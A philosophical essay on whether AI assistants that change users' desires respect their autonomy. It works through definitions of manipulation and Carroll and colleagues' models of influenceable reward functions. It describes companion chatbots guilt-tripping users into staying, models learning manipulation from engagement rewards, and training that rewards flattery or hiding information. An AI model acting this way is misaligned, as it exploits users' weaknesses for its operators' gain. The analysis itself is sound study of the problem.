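### The dieter's burger

When the dieter asks for a burger and says he has changed his mind, he may be hungry and have just walked past a restaurant. Or his doctor may have told him to stop the diet, or he may want to make an exception for a friend's birthday. He clearly meant his instruction to refuse for the first case, but he may not have thought about the others.

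By Washington's standard, the new request would win, because a hungry man understands what a burger is. Mill's view leads to the same result. He thought that if a bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, we should warn someone who wants to cross it but not stop them, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. These exceptions would apply to few people who want a burger.

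But Mill was writing about people who step in uninvited, and the dieter asked the assistant to. An assistant that declines to place an order also interferes much less than a hospital that admits someone against her will, since the dieter can still walk to the restaurant. So the assistant doesn't need to find him incapable before it keeps to his instruction for a while.

The assistant should remind him of what he said and ask what has changed. If his doctor has told him to stop the diet, it should drop the rule at once. If he has no particular reason, it could offer to cancel the rule the next morning if he still wants that, since a craving is unlikely to last that long. For the birthday, he can instead have one burger and keep his rule, just as Washington's law treats a competent patient who departs from a directive as waiving that provision, not revoking it.

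Ideally, the assistant would have asked him, when he gave the instruction, how long it should keep refusing and what would count as a good reason to stop. Jessica did something similar by describing in her document how she behaves when she is manic. Refusing him indefinitely would have taken away his power to revise his own rule, but he could never use the assistant to protect himself from a craving if it ordered the burger at once.

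### A criterion or a precaution

If the employee knew for certain that he would never regret losing his ambition, he would have no reason to want the change to be reversible, and its permanence would not make it any less his own. This suggests that for a single desire, reversibility is a precaution against mistakes rather than part of what makes a change autonomous.

A woman who could no longer question or revise any of her aims would lose some of her autonomy even if all those aims were excellent, just as Mill's slave would be unfree under a kind master. An assistant that removed this general capacity would wrong her whether or not she had made a mistake.

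The value of keeping a change reversible depends on how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be, and the drawbacks of keeping a way back. The smoker has little need for a way back, and an assistant that kept his craving easy to revive would be doing its job badly. The lonely woman could keep one evening a week for her friends, so that leaving the chatbot would not mean being alone. The employee would benefit most from a way back, because a better job may come up after he has stopped wanting one. Before he starts, the assistant could ask him to write down why he wants the promotion and suggest that he reread it in six months.

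## The view that manipulation lies in the influencer's conduct

The customer who briefly wanted an expensive watch had a complaint about what the assistant did, regardless of what happened to her desire. On the conduct view, whether a change of desire is legitimate or manipulative always depends on what the influencer did and aimed at, not on the state the other person ends up in. People already judge lies this way. A man who asserts what he thinks is false has lied even if nobody believes him or his claim turns out to be true.

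The view is useful to anyone who has to decide how to act before knowing the effects. A company can know what it is trying to do to its users even if it can't know what each of them will want in a year. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) similarly argues that there is little sense in forbidding manipulation if people can't tell whether they are doing it.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuading people with reasons and coercing them. They disagree about what it consists of, and whether the companion chatbot manipulates the lonely woman depends on which account is right.

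### The message at the door

Suppose that whenever a user says she is off to see a friend, her chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. She usually stays another half hour, and some evenings she cancels. After a few months she would rather stay in anyway. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that real companion apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when users try to leave.

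The woman could be reading the same words for different reasons. Perhaps the company's growth team tried forty versions of the message and kept the one after which users stayed longest. Perhaps the founder wrote it because he sincerely believes that the chatbot has feelings and that users should consider them. Or perhaps nobody wrote it, and the model came to produce it because the company trained it on users' ratings.

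### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think it can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. For Colburn, whether an influence is covert depends instead on whether the explanation for a desire could stay the same once the person knew the truth.

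The growth team's message exploits the woman's loneliness, but it is hard to say whether it is hidden. She can see that it makes her stay, but she doesn't know that the company chose it from forty versions for that purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it is running, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. If ignorance of the company's purpose is enough, the team is manipulating her. But suppose she reads a newspaper article about the forty versions and remembers it each evening as she cancels. By this definition, the manipulation has stopped, although the company has changed nothing.

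Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that whether the company manipulates her should depend on what the company does. Under this definition, it depends instead on her alertness, or on her luck in picking up the right newspaper. The definition also suggests that victims who could have spotted the trick are partly at fault, and it makes governments more likely to educate the public when they should restrain the companies.

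Some manipulation also seems to happen in the open. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels terrible and cancels the trip. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He openly drinks in front of her and describes the pleasures of drink so that she will relapse and lose the promotion to him.

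Carroll and colleagues, who think covertness is probably necessary, reply that a person who knows about an influence is open to persuasion if she assents to it and is being coerced if she doesn't. Neither description fits the woman once she has read the article, because the message gives her no good reason to stay and nothing prevents her from logging off. She may know that a program isn't lonely and still feel guilty. Ashton and Franklin side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that someone can manipulate us even when we know about the influence and understand how it works. That seems right, because many weaknesses still affect us after we have noticed them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about manipulation by language models, likewise says only that manipulation often operates covertly.

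Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation might be an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission. This is broad enough to cover a man who plays jazz records in the hope that his flatmate will come to like them, yet it leaves out unintended changes. Under this definition, the growth team manipulated the woman if it wanted her to prefer the chatbot to her friends, but not if it only wanted another half hour of her evening and changed her preferences as a by-product.

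### Leading someone astray

Noggle defines manipulation as trying to lead someone astray. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers that a manipulator can move, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. An act is manipulative if the influencer is trying to move someone away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them.

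Deception is therefore only one form of manipulation. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off. If Jack brings this up so that she will be too anxious to argue, he is manipulating her, even though what he says is true and she already knew it.

The same technique can be innocent if it instead leads a person to want what they already believe they have reason to want. Noggle counts it as therapy when a psychologist conditions a patient in this way. This would include the smoker who agreed to picture his morning cigarette together with his cough.

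The growth team doesn't believe that the chatbot is lonely. The team is trying to make the woman feel guilt that it considers baseless, so it manipulates her, whether or not she sees through the attempt. The founder doesn't manipulate her, because he thinks he is drawing her attention to something that matters. Noggle accepts this kind of result. He compares a sincere advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat, who is wrong but isn't lying. He adds that people who don't manipulate may be at fault in other ways. One could blame the founder, for example, for not checking whether his belief was true.

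For Noggle, then, whether a provider has manipulated someone depends entirely on the provider's state of mind, which is hard to find out. To know whether one person manipulated another into anger, he says, we would need to know how much anger the first thought appropriate, how angry he thought the other already was, and what he expected his words to do. Noggle concludes that we should mostly ask people to examine their own intentions. That is reasonable advice between friends, but it offers the woman little protection from a company that makes money from her staying, and in which the founder may be sincere while the growth team is not. However, companies keep records, and a spreadsheet that ranks forty messages by minutes gained is better evidence of their purpose than most people's memories would be.

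Nagging is another difficulty. If the chatbot simply asks her eleven times to stay and she gives in for the sake of peace, she may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that Noggle has since widened his theory, in a 2025 book, to cover such pressure. He now says that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that acting against one's own better judgement is one kind of mistake. The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure works that way.

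### Not caring whether someone sees a reason

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have to do, think or feel it. The manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed no such reasons.

This fits the growth team closely. It would have kept any words that worked, so it manipulated the woman, and her reading the newspaper doesn't change that. The sincere founder again doesn't manipulate her, since he chose the message to show her what he took to be a reason. But suppose he instead picked the line about loneliness because it keeps users at home, where he thinks they are better off with the chatbot than with unreliable friends. Klenk would then count him as a manipulator, because he cares whether the woman has reasons to stay but not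 whether his message shows them to her.

Klenk admits that his definition covers much ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. He therefore treats "manipulation" as a neutral word and leaves the question of when it is wrong to a further argument. The definition may also cover help that people ask for. An assistant that tells the smoker to wait ten minutes before lighting up chooses the exercise because it weakens cravings, and would choose it whether or not the exercise revealed any reason to quit. If Dill and Holton are right that cravings don't respond to reasons, useful methods will often be chosen this way. Klenk could say that this is harmless manipulation, because the smoker understood the exercise and agreed to it. But then the smoker's agreement makes it harmless, so the conduct view relies on the endorsement view to explain why.

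### When nobody wrote the message

These definitions assume an influencer with aims, which makes them hard to apply to a message that came out of training. Carroll and colleagues discuss cases where a system may manipulate people although its designers never meant it to. They describe four dimensions that a definition might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on a definition.

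A system has an incentive to do something if doing so raises its reward in training. One can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what the system does, what its actions affect, and what its makers trained it to maximize. If a path runs from its actions to its reward through some feature of the user, the system has an incentive to influence that feature. For the companion, the path might run from the message to the woman's attachment, then to longer and more highly rated conversations, and then to reward. This path matters more if training rewards results over many weeks, because a system can't make someone dependent in one reply.

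A system with an incentive to manipulate people doesn't necessarily do so, since it may have had too little data or training to learn how. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, because it may have learned to use guilt trips from novels in its training data.

Requiring intent is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. If a system trying random replies happens to produce a harmful one once, it seems wrong to call that manipulation, even if the reply would have earned a reward. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not excuse its designers.

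It is much harder to show that a particular model meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better by its own values. The chatbot sent the message, and it could have written "have a nice evening" instead. But a language model contains no readable list of what it expects and values, so the third requirement is hard to check. The model may not even represent the woman's attachment in a form that people would recognise. The check might be easier for a chatbot that displays its reasoning, if that reasoning actually produces its replies.

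Another way to look for intent is to watch what a system does when circumstances change. Suppose guilt stops keeping users in the conversation, and with further training the model switches to flattery, and then to cliffhangers, so that people stay just as long. That would look like planning. If the model kept sending the same ineffective message, habit or imitation would be a better explanation. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

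In 2021, Klenk raised a more basic doubt about whether machines can aim to reveal reasons at all, given that most could not grasp causes. That doubt looks much weaker now that assistants explain reasons fluently. But a model that can explain reasons may still produce wording because people rate it highly, and then its influence is careless in Klenk's sense even when the reasons are good.

Covertness raises the same questions about the woman's knowledge as before. On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it, so judging harm requires a comparison. If we compare the woman with how she was on the first evening, we may count every change as damage, including anything useful she learned. A fairer comparison is with how her preferences would have developed without the assistant (the no-assistant baseline). She might have spent those months with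 her friends, or alone watching television. Even if we knew which, someone would still have to decide whether that life was better than the one she has, which she says she is glad of.

### Good aims and manipulative means

A critic may object that the conduct view excuses too much when the influencer means well. The assistant that secretly worked reminders of the smoker's father's death into their chats was trying to give him a desire he wanted to have. On Noggle's 1996 account, it was apparently moving him towards the ideal, so it was counselling him, unless it was trying to cause more dread than it thought fitting. But most people would call the secret reminders manipulative.

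The other definitions handle this case better because they take into account how the assistant pursued its aim. Susser and colleagues would count this as manipulation because the influence was hidden and exploited the smoker's grief. For Klenk, it matters why the assistant chose those reminders. His father's death from lung disease is a real reason not to smoke, and an assistant could mention it to help him see that reason. This assistant slipped it into talk of recipes because dread is effective. Noggle can reply that a counsellor may act wrongly without manipulating, for instance by not respecting a person's right to reject the advice, and the smoker never had the chance to reject it. Whether or not the assistant manipulated him, the conduct view can condemn what it did if "conduct" includes the means as well as the goal.

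On this view, manipulating someone for their own good can still be justified on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He may be justified, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that the manipulation still counts against what he did. An AI assistant will rarely have this excuse, because it can usually remind the person of her decision and ask about it.

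### Changes that nobody intended

The opposite objection is that a person can lose autonomy without anyone intending it. If the model produced the message about loneliness by chance, and nobody at the company knew, the woman's evenings and friendships suffer exactly as they would have if the growth team had planned it.

A company's conduct includes more than its plans. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they are set on some result and reckless about how they get it. A company that rewards a model for keeping people talking, and never looks at how the model does it, fits this description fairly well. Once an employee has read complaints from users who keep cancelling on their friends, leaving the model as it is becomes a decision and so part of the company's conduct.

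That still leaves honest accidents, in which a careful company tested for such effects and missed one. Here a defender of the conduct view should concede that legitimate conduct by the influencer isn't enough to make a change autonomous. Nobody manipulated the woman, but her new preference may still have formed in a way that bypassed her judgement, as in Liu's case of the random radio signals. The same is true of the man with the job offer, if his neutral assistant shifted his priorities and nobody intended it or was careless about it. He has nobody to blame, but he still has reason to ask whether the priority is his own, and he can't settle that using the definitions of manipulation.

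## Whose judgement counts, the person before the change or the person after it

Suppose the man with the job offer thinks his partner's wishes should decide the matter, then talks to his assistant and an hour later thinks his career should. He now calls his earlier view timid, though before the conversation he would have called his new one selfish. At both times he approves of the priorities he has.

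Pettigrew points out that people's second-order desires often change along with their first-order ones, so they may not settle which priorities should count. If he adopted a child, he would come to prefer being someone who wants to be a parent. This is a problem for any theory on which autonomy depends on endorsement. A contented addict counts as autonomous if people only have to endorse their desires while they have them, but many devoted parents don't if the endorsement has to come beforehand.

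### Being glad afterwards

One simple answer is to ask people afterwards. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that a nudge passes if the person would be happy with it afterwards, given all the evidence, plenty of time and no lapses in reasoning. Suppose a library café lists its healthy dishes first, and a customer who wants a long life picks one of them. She would be happy with the nudge because it served an aim she already had.

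The test fails when the nudge changes the aim, as with the government that tricked a man into adopting a child. Pettigrew compares it to what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, and gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

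A natural fix is to ask the person both before and after the change. Pettigrew argues that this fails too, and a case in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) suggests one difficulty. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. A rule that requires later approval would forbid both options.

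### Averaging over a person's selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and to give each self a weight, with the weights summing to 1. To evaluate an option, the person multiplies the utility each self assigns to the outcome by that self's weight and adds up the results. If she is unsure what will happen, she uses her present beliefs about the probabilities.

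Pettigrew uses the example of Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation suits her better now because it leaves her a little more freedom. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

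Suppose, using invented numbers, that her past self, who cared even more about freedom, rates conservation 5 and the police 0, and her present self rates them 8 and 3. If she goes into conservation, her values stay the same and her future self rates it 8. If she joins the police, her future self rates that job 9. With equal weights, conservation scores (5 + 8 + 8) ÷ 3 = 7 and the police (0 + 3 + 9) ÷ 3 = 4, so she should choose conservation. If only her future self counted, the police would score higher, by 9 to 8. If her past and present selves share the remaining weight equally, the police score higher once her future self has more than five-sixths of the total weight.

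It is hard to say how much weight a person's past and future desires should get. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join a band. It isn't obvious that her old ambition should count at all. In another case, Fernando's pension scheme invites him to commit 10% of his pension to charity, with no way to withdraw. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He has to decide how much weight to give the opinion of his retired self, who will have to live with the decision.

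The selves must also measure utility on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to calculating the Earth's average temperature, which can't be done by mixing Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other. If Aneri's police self used numbers three times as large, her 9 would become 27 and the police job would score higher, 10 to 7, although she would be no happier in it.

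Pettigrew devised the rule for people making their own choices. An assistant could exploit it by influencing which future self comes about. Suppose the lonely woman's earlier self values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with the chatbot at 2. If the chatbot can turn her into someone who values an evening with it at 20, then with equal weights that evening scores 11, more than the evening with friends. Even if her later self gets only a small weight, the chatbot can still score higher if she can become devoted enough. One could give no weight to selves produced by manipulation, but would first need to know what counts as manipulation.

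### A model of people who change

AI developers face the same problem when they decide what to train a system to maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem mathematically, starting from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI system making decisions. The model contains the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

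In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person is always in some "cognitive state", and each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can therefore change both the world and the person. If an assistant gets someone to join a running club, the club fills her Tuesday evenings and may also make her love running. Any of her reward functions can score any step, so the model can represent someone who objects now to something she would later enjoy. When one way of behaving is best by all her reward functions, it doesn't matter which of them counts. Carroll and colleagues call the remaining cases normatively ambiguous.

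A cognitive state covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour don't separate the three well. The model may therefore treat the change in a soda drinker who comes to believe her dentist the same as the change in one who loses her taste for sugar.

A claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the no-assistant baseline, which in their model is the course the reward function would have taken if the system had always done nothing. Any departure from it is influence, including an accidental side effect. The baseline therefore shows whether an assistant changed someone, but not whether it should have. Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice to count showing ordinary news as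 doing nothing is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to being ordinary Bob. Ordinary Bob scores a step at −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and at 10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same two actions at 100 and −100, respectively.

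Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. Showing him the material scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, while doing nothing scores 10 at every step. The totals are 0 and 20 after two steps, 100 and 30 after three, and 800 and 100 after ten, so influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time do something similar, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

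Ordinary Bob would score all three steps at −300 for influence and 30 for doing nothing, while conspiracy-theorist Bob would score them at 300 for influence and −300 for doing nothing. Each version of Bob is sure of his answer and applies it even to the times when he is the other version.

If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score could be set far lower than −100, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding up scores also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, and it can give odd results when they don't. In another of the paper's examples, both of a person's selves prefer to be left alone, one by 5 to 0 and the other by 25 to 20. A system that adds up the scores will still influence the person for as long as it can, because the second self gives higher scores to everything.

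### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long-term planning. It covers cases in which a person has two possible reward functions, the result of every action is certain, and the change from the first function to the second is permanent. If the person's long-run average score per step could be higher after the change than the best average possible without it, a system that maximises the scores given at the time will always change the person, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the loss from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Suppose a woman loses 300 points in the unhappy weeks when she drifts away from her friends, then gains one point every evening afterwards. A chatbot that plans a month ahead will leave her friendships alone, but one that plans two years ahead will draw her away from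 her friends.

Developers can't solve this just by making systems plan less far ahead, because some kinds of influence work immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender picks only the next video, but does so by predicting how long the whole viewing session will last. If its engineers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are good enough, it will end up with the same strategy as a system that plans the whole session.

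### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Serving the person as they were at the start would leave Ordinary Bob in peace, but it can go wrong in other cases, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, and his assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

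By Derek's original standard, the assistant does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. He would then score his life at −10 at every step, and the assistant would keep encouraging him on the basis of a standard he no longer holds. It would also have changed his desires, although it aimed only to satisfy the ones he began with.

Derek's statement that happiness didn't matter is only a limited defence of the assistant, because accepting that poetry might make him unhappy is different from accepting that he might stop wanting to be a poet. Someone can sensibly ask for help through the miserable months of a project he still believes in, but it is much less clear that he can sensibly ask for help to continue once he has stopped believing in it.

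Serving the initial person can also lock in that person's desires. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. It will go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his ordinary self, it will convert him again. Asking him again periodically may not help, because while he is a conspiracy theorist he will say he wants more. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If it learns its goals from a man who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns even though he would have come to question them by himself.

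### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system, each of which relies on a different judge.

| Objective | Whose judgement it uses | What it recommends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert Bob; leave Derek alone | Favours turning people into selves who give high scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert Bob; push Derek into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
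| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave ordinary Bob alone; push Derek into poetry | Locks in old desires and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the assistant | Leave Bob alone; push Derek into poetry | Can't aim higher than the baseline, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no departure from the baseline allowed | Leave both alone | Rules out changes that people ask for |
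| Myopic reward | The present person, one step at a time | Leave ordinary Bob alone; push Derek into poetry | Overlooks later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen as the right judge | Depends on the self chosen | Someone has to choose, and serving that self may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave both alone | Often permits only inaction |

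Final reward matters most for AI assistants, because Carroll and colleagues think it resembles how developers commonly train them. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. But an answer may already have influenced people by the time they judge it. Unless developers take special measures, a model can therefore be rewarded for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison between final reward and this training is loose, since it treats reading a single answer as a small change in what the reader wants.

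The idea of a privileged reward has a long history in philosophy, where some writers appeal to what an ideally informed and impartial version of the person would want, though nobody can consult such a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, adds that better information helps with only some changes. If someone's desires change because they have learned something, an assistant can try to serve the desires they would have if well informed. But desires also change through drift, deliberate effort or transformation, and the new ones may be no better informed than the old.

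### Changes that every self prefers

The last objective in the table is meant to avoid choosing which self's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues call an assistant's behaviour unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the assistant doing nothing, according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the behaviours that pass this test, the system must choose one where no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale.

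Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer it to the other. But Taylor now thinks either career would be better than staying stuck, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

The selves often don't agree. Ordinary Bob's objection to the conspiracy theories is enough to rule them out, however much the other Bob would enjoy them. Doing nothing always passes the test, even when one of the selves hates it, because an option only has to be at least as good as doing nothing.

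The smoker seems to pass easily, since he wants to lose his craving and will be glad when it has gone. But the test counts every self the assistant could produce, including ones nobody means to produce. If the assistant were persuasive enough to make him a proud smoker who despised people for quitting, that self would have a veto too. The test may therefore allow a more persuasive assistant to do less. Excluding the proud smoker because only manipulation would create him would require a designer to decide which influences are legitimate, which the test was supposed to avoid.

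Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to take on that decision. They argue that AI alignment should govern how systems influence the development of people's preferences, and not just satisfy the preferences people have now. That development should be coherent and well informed, survive the person's reflection, be free of manipulation, and leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain. They also separate short-term wants from goals, identity and values, which would help an assistant tell a passing mood from a deeper change. These conditions are sensible, but a person's reflection can change along with their preferences, so designers would still have to say whether the earlier or the later reflection counts.

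### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

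These are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob, and no formula that looks only at the numbers can give both answers. (Diana's case is open to argument as well, since she may simply need a rest.)

Carroll and colleagues accept that a better model could in principle include what this one leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. Some of it is easy to name, such as how the change came about, which the scores don't record. Diana may have signed up for the trainer and can see what a nudge is for, while Bob asked for nothing and may not know why the videos keep appearing.

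The model also gives Bob no direct way to score the change from one Bob into the other, only the videos he watches. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for such changes. The model could then include people's preferences about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues describe. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that the model resembles a reward machine, which gives rewards according to the order of events, for instance only if someone eats dessert after the main course. A similar rule might help by counting a person's new desire only if they had agreed to the change before the assistant began to encourage it. The paper is mainly about groups, whose preferences can also shift if an AI system changes enough of their members.

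### Approval before and after a change

Approval given before a change can't be a product of that change, but the person gives it without knowing what the new desire will be like. Derek's case shows what can happen if that approval stays in force forever. Carroll and colleagues say their veto test generalises a rule they credit to Pettigrew, that people should approve of a change both before and after it, though Pettigrew brings up the rule only to reject it. The rule is too strict as a test of whether a desire is someone's own, since a reluctant father may come to love his child without anyone having manipulated him.

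The two judgements are more useful if they answer different questions. The person before the change can decide whether the assistant may start, because only they can be asked at that point. The person during and after the change can decide whether it should continue, because they have to live with the result. Derek's assistant could then encourage him because he was ambitious, and his misery a few months later would be a reason to stop. Ordinary Bob would never have let the system start. Diana could have given the trainer permission on a day when she had energy, which would put her in much the same position as the dieter.

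The lonely woman never gave the chatbot permission to encourage her attachment, so it should not have done so. That does not entitle an assistant to change her back now. She is glad of the attachment, and removing it without asking would be a second change she had not agreed to.

The man with the job offer didn't ask for a change either. How far he should trust his new view depends on what happened in the conversation. If he learned that his partner could easily find work in the other city, his later judgement is better informed and deserves more weight. If his ambition only grew as he talked, neither judgement is better informed, and he would do well to wait a few days and talk to his partner before accepting the job.

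## What coaching studies show about guided change and ownership

Even if the smoker approves of losing his craving before, during and after the change, people can disagree about who changed him. Suppose his assistant asks every few days why he wants to stop, reminds him of his best answers and helps him plan the next week. Some people could say he is the author of the change, because the reasons and decisions are his. Others could say the assistant shares the authorship, because it chose which of his reasons to bring up again and never asked what he would miss.

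Psychologists have studied this kind of guidance for decades, and several groups have recently run trials in which an AI system guides people. Trials can measure what people do afterwards, how motivated they are, and whether they feel a goal is their own, but they can't settle who authored a change.

### Self-determination theory

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people stay motivated and do well when they can satisfy three needs: autonomy, competence, and relatedness, which is closeness to other people. Autonomy here means acting willingly instead of under pressure, so a person can be autonomous while accepting help. Someone who gladly follows a coach's advice is autonomous in this sense, but someone who follows it to avoid a scolding is not.

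Deci and Ryan sort reasons for pursuing a goal by how fully a person has made them their own. A smoker's motivation to quit is external if he quits because his insurer charges smokers more, introjected if he quits to avoid feeling ashamed, and identified if he thinks his health is worth the effort. Motivation is intrinsic when the activity itself is rewarding, which is more often true of taking up running than of giving up cigarettes. The theory predicts that people will be less committed to a choice they made under outside pressure.

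*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) uses these distinctions to calculate a score called self-concordance. Participants rated each kind of motivation for a goal from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the identified and intrinsic ratings minus the sum of the introjected and external ratings, so it runs from −8 to 8. Suppose the smoker gives 5 for identified, 1 for intrinsic, 4 for introjected and 2 for external. His score is (5 + 1) − (4 + 2) = 0. If an assistant helps him stop feeling ashamed, so that his introjected rating drops to 1, his score rises to 3, even though his belief that his health is worth the effort hasn't changed.

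This score measures how autonomous people feel, which can differ from how autonomous they are in the philosophers' sense. Huxley's conditioned citizens would probably score near the top. The ashamed smoker scores 0, yet he may have thought about quitting for years and endorse it completely. A drop in people's scores after coaching would be a reason to check whether the coach had pressured them, but steady or rising scores wouldn't show that they were governing themselves.

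### How motivational interviewing works

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. It suits people who are ambivalent about changing. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's four core techniques as open-ended questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries.

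Suppose the smoker tells a counsellor that he wants to quit but that cigarette breaks are the only breaks he gets at work. She asks an open question about what life without cigarettes would be like, rather than warning him about cancer. He says he could chase his daughter round the park without wheezing. She reflects this back: "You want to be able to keep up with her." He agrees and adds that he once went three weeks without smoking but doubts he could do it again. She affirms that three weeks took determination. Then she summarises: he needs his breaks, he wants to keep up with his daughter, and he has managed without cigarettes before. She asks what he would like to do next, and he suggests walking round the block at eleven o'clock instead of smoking.

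The plan and every reason in this conversation came from him, but the counsellor steered him by asking a question that would produce "change talk". Practitioners use that term for statements in favour of changing, and call statements against it "sustain talk". If she had instead asked what he enjoyed about smoking and reflected those answers, he might have talked himself into continuing to smoke.

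Her steering seems acceptable because he had asked for help to quit. It also passes Colburn's test, since he would still want to keep up with his daughter if the steering were explained to him. The man with the job offer, by contrast, hasn't chosen a direction, so a counsellor who asked him only about his career would be choosing one for him, even if he supplied all the reasons.

Miller and Rollnick say that when a counsellor shouldn't favour either option, she should stay neutral and give both sides equal attention. They also say that the more she is personally invested in a particular outcome, the less appropriate it is for her to draw out the client's reasons for it. If a company earns more when the lonely woman stays in, its chatbot shouldn't use this method to help her decide whether to go out.

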